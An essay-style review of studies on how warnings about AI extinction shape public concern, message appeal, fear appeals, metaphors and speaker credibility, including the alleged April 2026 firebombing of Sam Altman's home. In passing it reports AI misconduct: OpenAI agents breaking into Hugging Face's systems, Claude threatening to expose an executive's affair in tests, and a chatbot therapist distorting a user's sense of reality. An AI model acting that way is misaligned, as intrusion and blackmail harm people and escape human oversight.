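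*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test of whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

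Hoes and Gilardi had three groups of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about AI's existential threats, another about its immediate dangers and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were based on real ones, which ChatGPT rewrote in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great the impact would be if they happened.

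The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi also adjusted the p-values for the number of tests, because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance and three or four would look significant by chance alone at the usual 5% threshold.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
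|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
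| Impact of immediate risks | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Ratings of immediate risks mostly did not fall, as they should have if the headlines distracted people from those risks. Six of the seven estimated effects on these ratings were slightly positive, though only one of the six was clearly distinguishable from zero. The exception was in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, perhaps because job losses look smaller next to the end of humanity. That result just missed significance after adjustment and did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random.

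In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if existential harm means the end of humanity. Perhaps people give a high number to anything very bad. If so, the impact scale is a poor measure of how much worse they think one harm is than another.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, takes the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong. Hoes's own summary, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, is that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The post also objects to the phrase "sci-fi doom" in Hoes's announcement of the results, and makes the fair point that any bias she had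 must have run against her finding.

A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee has limited time and a foundation has limited money. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for some rankings, which force a choice, but they based their published test on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, finds the experiments hard to reconcile with the simple claim that extinction talk distracts individuals from present harms, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI make documented harms less visible. Critics have little evidence that extinction talk makes ordinary people indifferent to bias or job losses. Their claim about institutions is still open, and testing it would require comparing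 budgets, hearings and news coverage before and after the warnings of 2023.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Even if talk of extinction doesn't harm the ethics camp, it may not help safety advocates much either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings about AI make Americans most inclined to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Two of the four worked for the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure over AI risk. The others worked for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take extinction seriously and say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see that message fail. But people who advise on messages have a professional interest in showing that the choice of message matters.

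The team wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages drawn at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each respondent therefore saw a given message about three times on average. Blue Rose Research used this method, called "maxdiff", to rank political issues. The team weighted the sample by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

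Messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children also did very well, with little variation among the three. Messages about weapons scored in the middle. Respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. It was the weakest or second-weakest theme in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

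Three sentences are a small sample of what could be said about a theme, so one message can shift a theme's score considerably. A message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real pulled down the average for mental health. Without it, the theme would have scored around zero, meaning that respondents picked it as best about as often as worst. Better-written warnings about extinction might also have scored higher, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the style of the message. The test was also run in 2025, most of a year before the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation. Those events gave people a concrete example of AI out of control that the messages could not have used.

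Trippenbach and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. People avoid reminders of death, although how fear affects behaviour is a separate question. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes a forecast of rapidly self-improving AI feel unrealistic. And they engage more readily with things they can relate to their own lives. Parents can imagine a chatbot harming their child, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover. The team notes that worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed low through the warnings of 2023, while news of a Californian teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot brought a surge of searches in August 2025. They acknowledge that search data is only a rough guide, and that nobody has shown that these psychological mechanisms affect how people respond to AI risk.

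The nuclear war film *The Day After* (1983) is a counterexample, since it moved millions of viewers with a catastrophe that had never happened. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities and that many viewers remembered the bombing of other cities in the Second World War. If they are right, extinction messages may become more effective as people see more incidents involving AI.

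### Why concern and action come apart

Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read warnings of extinction think catastrophe more plausible. Trippenbach and colleagues found that such warnings rank last. Both findings can be true, partly because the ranking came from maxdiff, which measures only relative appeal. Suppose that three people in a hundred would sign a petition if they read nothing, twelve after a message about jobs, eleven after one about children and six after one about extinction. The extinction message would come last even though it doubled the number of signatures. It would also come last if it put people off and only one person signed. Without a control group, we cannot tell from the ranking which of these is closer to the truth.

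The two studies also asked about different things. Before people act on a danger, they have to think it possible, consider it likely enough to bother with, feel that it concerns them and believe they can do something that would help. Headlines about extinction affect whether people think the danger possible, and perhaps how likely they consider it. This would also explain why some voters in The Argument's poll thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues.

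People can worry about a danger without acting on it politically. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. So job loss, the theme that did best in the message test, could worry many workers but lead few of them to write to Congress.

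If people don't act on extinction because it feels distant, making the danger feel close should help. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested that general idea at the University of Michigan, though with science funding and satellite security instead of AI risk. The system asks a person about their life and writes the opening of a story in which a policy failure affects them. The person then continues the story for six or seven minutes while the system offers short continuations. In the first experiment, with 1,007 participants, the story began with a 14-month wait for a specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the second, with 894 participants, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted daily life.

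Participants were randomly assigned to this exercise, to an expert-written story on the same issue, or to writing with the system about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effect of the personalised story in standard deviations.

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, against the expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
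| How close the risk felt, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Both risks came to feel closer by almost the same amount, but attitudes to policy changed much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had already made up their minds about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and ideology explained more of the variation in people's views on it. Among participants who knew a fair amount about science funding, the story had almost no effect on attitudes. The questions used to measure attitudes may also have contributed to the difference. For science funding, participants said how much American science had benefited them and what share of federal spending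 one agency should get. For satellites, they answered seven questions, including whether they would vote against a politician who cut security funding. The team looked for other explanations and found less support for them, but did not test its own directly.

It is hard to say whether AI is more like science funding or satellites. Like science funding, it gets a great deal of news coverage. But as with satellites, most people had thought little about the danger, an AI takeover, before 2026, and worry about it does not yet follow party lines closely. If Ashkinaze and colleagues are right, personal stories about AI would change the most minds among people who have not yet taken a side.

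Such stories can also go wrong. The 14-month wait helped some participants picture the problem, but others rejected it as unrealistic, and one found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Some became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy behind it. A detailed account of how AI takes over, such as *AI 2027*, runs both risks, because its dates and mechanisms make the story easier to imagine but also give sceptical readers something specific to reject.

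### Human words for machines

Many critics argue that writing that a model "thinks", "decides" or "hallucinates" encourages readers to see a mind where there is only software, and so inflates both hopes and fears. If they are right, a small change of wording could greatly change how people see AI risk.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), by Hou, Hao and colleagues at New York University and Boston University, reports an experiment on that question. The team recruited Americans without a computing background through Prolific between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Half of the main packets were about large language models and half about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. The team edited each packet into two versions that differed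 in how human they made the AI sound. In one, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

This comes close to an equivalency frame, although critics of anthropomorphic language would deny that the two versions mean the same thing. The four main groups had 718 people after the team excluded those who failed a reading test. On 12 of 13 outcomes, including loss of human control and AI's effect on society, the combined results favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference. The result was inconclusive for the other outcome, whether AI would match human teachers.

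Another 97 people read what the team called the Doomsday packet. It contained extracts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and a report by Anthropic on tests in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The team used it to check whether any text could change opinions in one sitting. After reading it, people had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe.

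The team measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the answers would be if opinions had changed and if they had not. The factor in favor of a change was about 147,000 to one for the effect on society and 37 to one for safety testing. Bayes factors don't measure how large the change was.

The result for loss of control was inconclusive, even though the packet was largely about that subject, possibly because the team asked different questions about it before and after the reading. That makes a change harder to detect in 97 people. The questions about safety testing also changed, and the analysis compared readers' answers only with their own earlier answers, so some of the apparent loss of confidence could come from the different questions. The result for society is more reliable because participants answered the same question twice.

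Hou and colleagues conclude that what a text says may matter more than its style. That seems right for a single reading, but they add that small effects could add up when people meet the same language every day. Like their study, the experiments with headlines, campaign messages and personalised stories were limited to a single session. All of them measured reactions within minutes, in people who had agreed to take part and who heard no opposing argument. Outside a survey, most people would never finish seven pages about AI catastrophe, and those who did might hear the opposite case the next day. Chong and Druckman's work suggests that much of the effect would then fade or cancel out. On the other hand, no survey can reproduce the effect of hearing nearly everyone who builds AI describe it in the same way for years.

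### Machine gods

A metaphor can frame a debate for years. One that spread in 2026 describes advanced AI as a "machine god". The technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose gave that name to a podcast with the American broadcaster NPR. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had obtained a major result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson then wrote that accepting the coming machine god was now "the epistemic bare minimum". He conceded that the movement warning of AI doom looks like an apocalyptic religion, but argued that people now needed only to follow the news to believe in it, without taking arguments and extrapolations on faith.

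The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks the metaphor of AI as a god does damage because it leaves out most of what matters. Once people accept that a god is coming, the only question left is whether it will be kind. He notes that *AI 2027* and its successor, *AI 2040*, roughly agree about what AI will become and differ mainly over whether it will share human aims. The debate in Washington has become a fight over whether to slow the god's arrival or speed it up.

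Farrell also doubts that a godlike AI is coming. He thinks intelligence greater than ours is very probably possible, but he thinks it very unlikely that high intelligence requires strong intentions of its own, or that current AI designs lead to superintelligence. Multiplying the three probabilities makes the situation that safety advocates fear most very unlikely. He gives no figures, but 95%, 10% and 10%, for example, would give just under 1%.

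Farrell's alternative, developed with colleagues, treats AI as a social and cultural technology. Writing, markets and bureaucracies let people draw on knowledge that no individual could hold, and on this account a large language model is more like them than like a new kind of mind. The mathematician Nestor Guillen applied the idea to the prospect of AI solving famous mathematical problems. He argued that mathematicians could take communal pride in an interesting new idea from a language model, since the model draws on what their community has built. Aaronson saw the same kind of success as a sign that a superior intelligence was approaching. Guillen's reading leads to questions about who deserves credit, who controls the system and how the community that produced the knowledge will survive. Farrell admits that he has a stake in this alternative, but says he wants it to coexist with other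 ways of thinking about AI, not replace them.

A defender of the metaphor could first question Farrell's probabilities. Farrell calls the three propositions somewhat interrelated, so simply multiplying their probabilities may give the wrong answer. The danger also does not depend on all three. Even if intelligence does not require intentions, companies are deliberately training agents to pursue goals. And if current designs fall short of superintelligence, later ones might not. Even a 1% chance of human extinction would also be a good reason to spend a lot of time asking what the machines will want.

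The alternative metaphor also leaves things out. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, and no library has ever done anything like that. Farrell could reply that markets and bureaucracies also do things nobody intended, sometimes terrible ones, and that societies have long experience of restraining them. The defender would then ask whether those methods still work on something that can plan around them, which is a substantive disagreement about AI that neither metaphor settles.

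Many safety advocates could make their case without the word "god". Their argument requires only a system that is more capable than people and has aims that conflict with theirs. "God" also suggests that the system would be all-powerful and that its arrival is inevitable. The suggestion of inevitability is particularly unhelpful to people who are asking governments to stop such a system from being built.

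The experiment by Hou and colleagues is weak evidence that Farrell worries too much about words, because he is less concerned with whether a metaphor changes a reader's opinion in an afternoon than with which questions journalists and legislators stop asking. A better test would compare the questions raised at hearings and in news coverage when people describe AI as a machine god with those raised when they describe it as a technology that people own and use.

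## Fear, hopelessness and the question of violence

Someone who believes that a hostile, godlike AI is inevitable has good reason to be afraid but little reason to write to her senator about it. Critics of safety advocates say that this kind of fear paralyses most people who feel it. Some also say that it drives a few to violence, a claim they pressed after a man allegedly attacked Sam Altman's home in April 2026. Psychologists have studied the paralysis for decades, mostly in connection with health, but they know much less about whether warnings of catastrophe lead to violence.

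### How a fear appeal is meant to work

A fear appeal is a message meant to change what people do by frightening them. In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high school students one of three lectures on tooth decay, and the students who heard the most alarming one changed their habits least. Later experimenters often found that frightening messages worked better than mild ones. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed her extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain both results.

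Suppose a woman reads a leaflet about a cancer that a screening test can catch early. According to Witte, she first judges how bad the disease is (severity) and how likely she is to get it (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or remote, she throws the leaflet away. If it frightens her, she then judges whether the test works (response efficacy) and whether she could take it (self-efficacy). If she is satisfied on both counts, she tries to control the danger by booking a test. If she thinks the test is useless, or cannot afford it, she tries to control her fear instead. She might tell herself that cancer doesn't run in her family, avoid the subject, or decide that the health service is trying to manipulate her.

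On this account, fear helps only while people think they can cope with the danger. Once the danger seems more than they can handle, a more frightening message makes their response worse.

Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this and several rival theories in *Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis of 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. They compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. On a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, the frightened group averaged 0.29 standard deviations further in the recommended direction. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of the frightened group would be above the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if the messages had made no difference.

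The effect was about twice as large when the message included a statement that people could do something effective (roughly 0.4 compared with 0.2). It was also larger when the message depicted the danger as severe and likely to affect the audience, when it recommended a one-time action instead of a repeated one, and when more of the audience were women. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

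That last finding fits poorly with Witte's model, which implies that fear without a remedy does harm. In 2013 Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok got results closer to her prediction by including only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In those experiments a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, but just six studies met their conditions. A frightening message probably loses much of its effect if it leaves out the remedy, but it is uncertain whether such a message makes people less likely to act than if they had heard nothing.

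### A danger nobody can remove alone

A woman who takes a screening test lowers her own risk whatever her neighbours do, but nobody can lower their risk from an AI takeover alone. A person deciding whether to campaign has to judge whether the policy would work and whether her effort would help bring it about. She might think a treaty would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 5% and still see, correctly, that one more letter to Congress will hardly change the chance of a treaty. People do vote and march under the same conditions, so they must be judging what a group can achieve together, which psychologists call collective efficacy. Most of the health experiments did not have to account for collective efficacy.

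People also disagree about the remedies. Opponents of a pause in AI development say it would hand the lead to China, and a listener who believes them will consider a pause useless or harmful. The health research is encouraging for campaigners in one respect, because fear appeals worked best for single acts, and signing a petition or voting is a single act.

Climate change is a closer comparison to AI risk than cancer is. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The intervention designed to arouse negative emotions increased people's willingness to share information about climate change the most, by about 12%. Asking people to write a letter to a member of a future generation increased support for climate policy the most, but by only 2.6%. None of the 11 got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for tree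 planting, and several got them to do less. A frightening warning about AI may similarly spread well online without getting people to put in much effort.

### Two warnings about AI

The pause letter follows Witte's recipe fairly closely. The Future of Life Institute asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and then made a specific request. It also assured readers that the remedy was possible, because society had paused other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning. The letter was weak on self-efficacy, because ordinary readers could sign it but only the laboratories could pause, and none of the leading ones did.

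Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* appeared on LessWrong on 1 April 2022, and the date left some readers unsure how literally to take it. He wrote that it was "obvious at this point that humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem", the problem of making advanced AI pursue the aims its makers intend. Because he considered survival out of reach, he argued that people should help humanity die with more dignity, which he measured by how much their work improved the odds of survival. This gave researchers a reason to keep going, but a general reader who took the post literally would have judged the threat total and any response useless. Witte would expect such a reader to change the subject or find a reason to dismiss Yudkowsky.

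Tannenbaum's results apply less well to this post than they seem to. A leaflet that leaves out the remedy lets readers think of one, but Yudkowsky told his readers that none would work, which few health campaigners would do. In his defence, he was writing for people who already worked on the problem, and someone who believes the chances are that poor cannot add hope for effect without misleading readers.

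A high probability of disaster does not by itself make a message hopeless. Suppose one advocate puts the chance of extinction at 95% if the companies carry on and 10% under an enforced treaty, while another puts it at 30% whatever governments do. The first forecast sounds more alarming, but it gives people something to work for, because a treaty would cut the risk by 85 percentage points. If the second is right, no government action would reduce the risk. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, implies that people can avoid the disaster by not building the technology. Listeners may miss the condition, especially when a headline or a clip shortens the title to "everyone dies".

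### The attack of April 2026

At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's property in San Francisco and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. Nobody was injured. Less than two hours later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to an FBI agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), Moreno-Gama had told guards he was there to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police also found a document, apparently written by him, that discussed "our impending extinction" from AI and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. He wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, he had to "lead by example".

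The state charges in the San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) include attempted murder and arson. The Associated Press (2026) identified the alleged victims as Altman and a security guard. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) lists possible federal sentences of five to 20 years for attempting to destroy property with explosives and up to ten years for possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes incendiary devices. In the same release, US Attorney Craig Missakian said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" an intention to change public policy or coerce officials. Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* reported, without that condition, that federal authorities were already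 labelling it terrorism.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* describes the bail hearing that followed. The prosecutor said Moreno-Gama had planned for weeks. His lawyer said he had no criminal record and had been seeing a psychiatrist since February for problems including psychosis. The judge acknowledged that he might be "seriously mentally ill" but kept him in custody as a danger to the public. The defence has also disputed the seriousness of the crime. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) quotes his lawyer calling it "a property crime at best".

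*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel and might have been an accomplice. The last reported hearing was on 8 July. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. The suspect's lawyer said that he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack. No trial had yet tested either side's account.

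The argument over blame began within hours. In a blog post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who is Daniel Alejandro Moreno-Gama?*, Altman wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". He mentioned an "incendiary article" published a few days earlier, which the newspaper took to be a New Yorker piece about whether people could trust him. If so, he thought first of words about his own character. Fortune ran the Associated Press story by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, under a headline that called the suspect an "AI doomer", a term critics also use for people who sign open letters.

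### The airstrike sentence

Some critics say safety advocates have openly called for violence. They nearly always cite an article by Yudkowsky that TIME published on 29 March 2023, a week after the pause letter. He argued that the letter's six-month pause was far too short. He wrote that if anyone built superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with governments tracking sales of the necessary chips. He said that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of these chips, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

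The podcaster Liron Shapira, a member of the campaign group PauseAI, remembers Marc Andreessen citing the word "airstrikes" as proof that the movement had turned violent. After the attack on Altman's home, Shapira invited anyone who agreed with Andreessen onto his show. His guest was Steven Balik, an investor and writer who calls Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist". Balik said that anyone who mentions airstrikes deserves the name. He also blamed the AI companies. He said their talk of singularities and magic leaves people confused and shut out when they want to know what the technology is for.

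Shapira replied that Yudkowsky was describing how governments would enforce a treaty. Governments ultimately back most of their rules with force, including tax law, and a person who supports income tax is not inviting citizens to attack tax evaders. Unlike a man with a firebomb, a government can publish a rule, warn the people who break it and answer for what it does. Soon after his article appeared, Yudkowsky added a note explaining that he had named the force openly because he thinks politics rests on force and writers should admit it.

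Shapira's reply answers the charge of inciting private violence, but it makes the proposal sound milder than it was. The sentence in the TIME article concerns a country outside the agreement, which has broken no promise. Under the UN Charter, states may use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, so bombing such a country's data centre would be hard to justify legally and could start a war. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 raised similar questions. The Security Council condemned it and others defended it as prevention, but both sides understood that they were arguing about what states may do. Critics of the article have a strong case that its policy is reckless, but a poor case that it asks anyone to firebomb a house, and the FBI affidavit does not mention the article.

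### Whether the warnings lead to violence

A more careful version of the charge is that advocates tell a mass audience that AI will probably kill everyone, that some listeners believe them, and that this belief makes people more willing to use violence. On this view, even advocates who don't want violence are partly to blame for it, or should at least speak differently.

Nobody disputes that some people hear the warnings and believe them. The suspect seems to have been one of them. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) reports that before the attack, the suspect told the makers of a podcast that AI would probably end the human race. It is harder to explain why he acted on that belief as he did.

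Abrams argues that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk and feel less bound by ordinary morality. Her examples include the Islamic State, the anti-technology bomber Ted Kaczynski and the Zizians, a small group on the fringe of the rationalist community that she says investigators have linked to six deaths. But a search for apocalyptic beliefs that starts with violent groups will find plenty and miss the believers who never hurt anybody. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. The Zizians also fit her argument poorly, because the dead included a landlord and a Border Patrol agent, which does not look like a campaign against AI companies.

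Some critics argue that anyone who sincerely expected extinction would turn to violence, so advocates who stay peaceful must be either insincere or dangerous. This argument assumes that violence would reduce the danger. Killing one executive would leave the other companies, their chips and their research intact, and would probably turn the public against the cause. The political scientist Omar Wasow (2020) studied American protests of the 1960s and found that white voters near violent protests moved towards the Republicans, while those near non-violent ones moved towards the Democrats. Riots differ from assassination attempts, but his results suggest that violence can help the other side. Most people also think murder is wrong even when a forecast seems to justify it, and forecasts are often mistaken.

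Nathan Kalmoe's *Fueling the Fire* (2014) is the best-known experimental work on violent political language. Before the 2010 American elections, Kalmoe ran three experiments, two of them on nationally representative samples. People read one of two versions of a political advertisement that differed only in a few words, with the candidate promising either to "fight" or to "work" for voters. They then answered questions about violence against political authority, for instance whether physical force is sometimes the only way to stop bad government. The fighting words increased support for violence among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults. Such an effect can matter even if it barely changes the average, because a politician who addresses millions will reach some young, aggressive people.

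Kalmoe's experiments do not quite test the charge against safety advocates, though. He studied violent metaphors, and a forecast of extinction is frightening but is not a metaphor for fighting. He also measured attitudes, which poorly predict who will commit a crime. Sean Westwood and colleagues (2022) found that surveys greatly exaggerate support for political violence, because inattentive people answer at random and vague questions leave respondents to imagine anything from a shove to a murder. With clearer questions and attentive respondents, the typical estimate of Americans' support for partisan violence fell from 18.5% to 2.9%.

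Hopelessness may matter more than fear. Witte's model predicts that people who think nothing can be done will avoid the subject, not that they will become violent. A man who attacks an executive must think something can be done, though he may have given up on lawful means. Nicole Tausch and colleagues (2011) surveyed German students protesting against tuition fees, Muslims in India and Muslims in Britain. People who thought their group could achieve its aims were more inclined towards ordinary protest, while those who doubted it, or who felt contempt for their opponents, were more inclined to support extreme action. These are correlations, and extreme views could produce the doubt rather than result from it. If the pattern holds for AI, the messages to worry about are those that portray politics as useless and the people who run AI companies as beneath contempt, neither of which is necessary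 to warn of extinction.

### What one attack can show

If the prosecutors are right, the attack shows that a person who fears extinction from AI can turn to violence and give that fear as his reason. To know whether the warnings caused the attack, we would have to know what he would have done without them. A jury may decide what he intended, but it will not decide whether the warnings caused the attack. His lawyers say that he was psychotic. People with psychosis often build their delusions from whatever is in the news, so without AI he might have fixed on something else, or he might have harmed nobody.

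One case is also weak evidence of how common such violence is. If The Argument's poll is right, more than 40 million American voters think AI is likely to cause extinction. One alleged attacker among so many doesn't show that believers are more violent than anyone else. But even a tiny rate can be serious. If the warnings drove one believer in ten million to violence, there would be about four attackers, and the next one might succeed.

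People easily see patterns that aren't there. Two days after the firebombing, somebody fired a shot from a moving vehicle near Altman's home, and Shapira described it as a kind of copycat attack. But The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing of OpenAI CEO* reports that police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm, and mentions no connection with their opinions about AI.

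### Who is to blame

Safety groups point out that they forbid violence. The suspect had posted about 30 messages on PauseAI's forum on Discord, a chat service. Fox LA reports that he did so about two years before the attack. Shapira doesn't remember the exact words, but says that some of the messages hinted that the suspect might take matters into his own hands, and that other members firmly told him this was not what they did. Artvoice's *Daniel Moreno-Gama Was Arrested Outside OpenAI With Kerosene And A Hit List* (2026) quotes PauseAI's statement that violence is "antithetical to everything we stand for", and says that the group banned him after news of the attack. The Future of Life Institute also condemned it. This is good evidence of what the groups want, but it doesn't show that their rules work, since a rule against violence has little influence on a man who last posted two years earlier.

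Advocates also say that a true warning does not become false because somebody misuses it. If a person shouts "fire" and the crowd tramples someone, the injury is no evidence that the building wasn't burning. This is correct, and it means that pointing to the attack can't refute the case for AI risk. But the argument applies only to the parts of the warning that are true. An advocate who says that death is certain when the evidence supports a serious possibility has frightened people more than the facts justify, and can't defend himself by citing a more modest claim he did not make. The truth of a forecast also doesn't excuse speaking about named individuals with contempt.

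Anyone who blames frightening language for violence has to apply the same standard to all sides. Abrams does, and directs much of her criticism at the industry. She quotes Altman telling a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and Elon Musk calling AI a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation. She thinks executives should be open about the dangers but should stick to facts and back their warnings with careful development, which competition makes difficult. The standard also applies to insults against campaigners. When Balik called Yudkowsky an esoterrorist, Shapira asked whether that was not also agitation. If speakers are responsible for what an unstable listener might do, people who call campaigners terrorists are taking the same kind of risk with the campaigners' lives.

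American law defines incitement much more narrowly. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish a speaker for advocating violence only if he intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Neither a forecast of extinction nor Yudkowsky's airstrike sentence comes close to meeting that test. People can reasonably hold speakers to a stricter moral standard, which includes some thought for the least stable people in the audience. Altman asked for something like this after the attack, when he wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Advocates could easily meet part of that request by telling frightened people what they can lawfully do. If Tannenbaum's results apply even partly to politics, this would also make their warnings more persuasive.

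## How the speaker's character and oddness are used

Listeners often judge the person giving a warning before they judge the message, however carefully it is worded. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, many commentators paid less attention to his claims than to the community he came from. Some mocked it. Others made the more serious argument that its members would be alarmed whatever the evidence, so their alarm is weak evidence of danger. People who reject that argument still need to answer it.

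### What makes a speaker credible

Source credibility is the weight an audience gives a statement because of who made it. It depends mainly on whether the audience thinks the speaker knows the subject (expertise) and would tell them the truth (trustworthiness). Similarity also matters, because people tend to assume that someone like them wants the same things they do.

In an experiment published in 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on four disputed subjects, including whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Some students thought the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Across the four subjects, a net 23% moved towards the author's view when they trusted the source, compared with about 7% when they didn't. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, which psychologists call the sleeper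 effect. The students seemed to remember what they had read but no longer connect it with the source.

Similarity can even outweigh expertise. Timothy Brock (1965) had salesmen in a paint shop recommend a paint to customers. Some said they had recently used about as much of it as the customer needed, and others said they had used 20 times as much. Customers more often followed the less experienced salesmen, whose paint jobs had been similar in size to their own.

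An AI researcher who talks unlike anyone her listeners know may therefore persuade few of them, even if they accept that she is an expert. Nadia Bashir and colleagues (2013) found something similar with environmentalists. They gave people the same article about climate change and varied only the description of its author. Readers were less inclined to adopt greener habits when the author was described as a stereotypical activist who held rallies outside chemical laboratories than when he was described as someone who raised money for local groups.

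### Scientists who take sides

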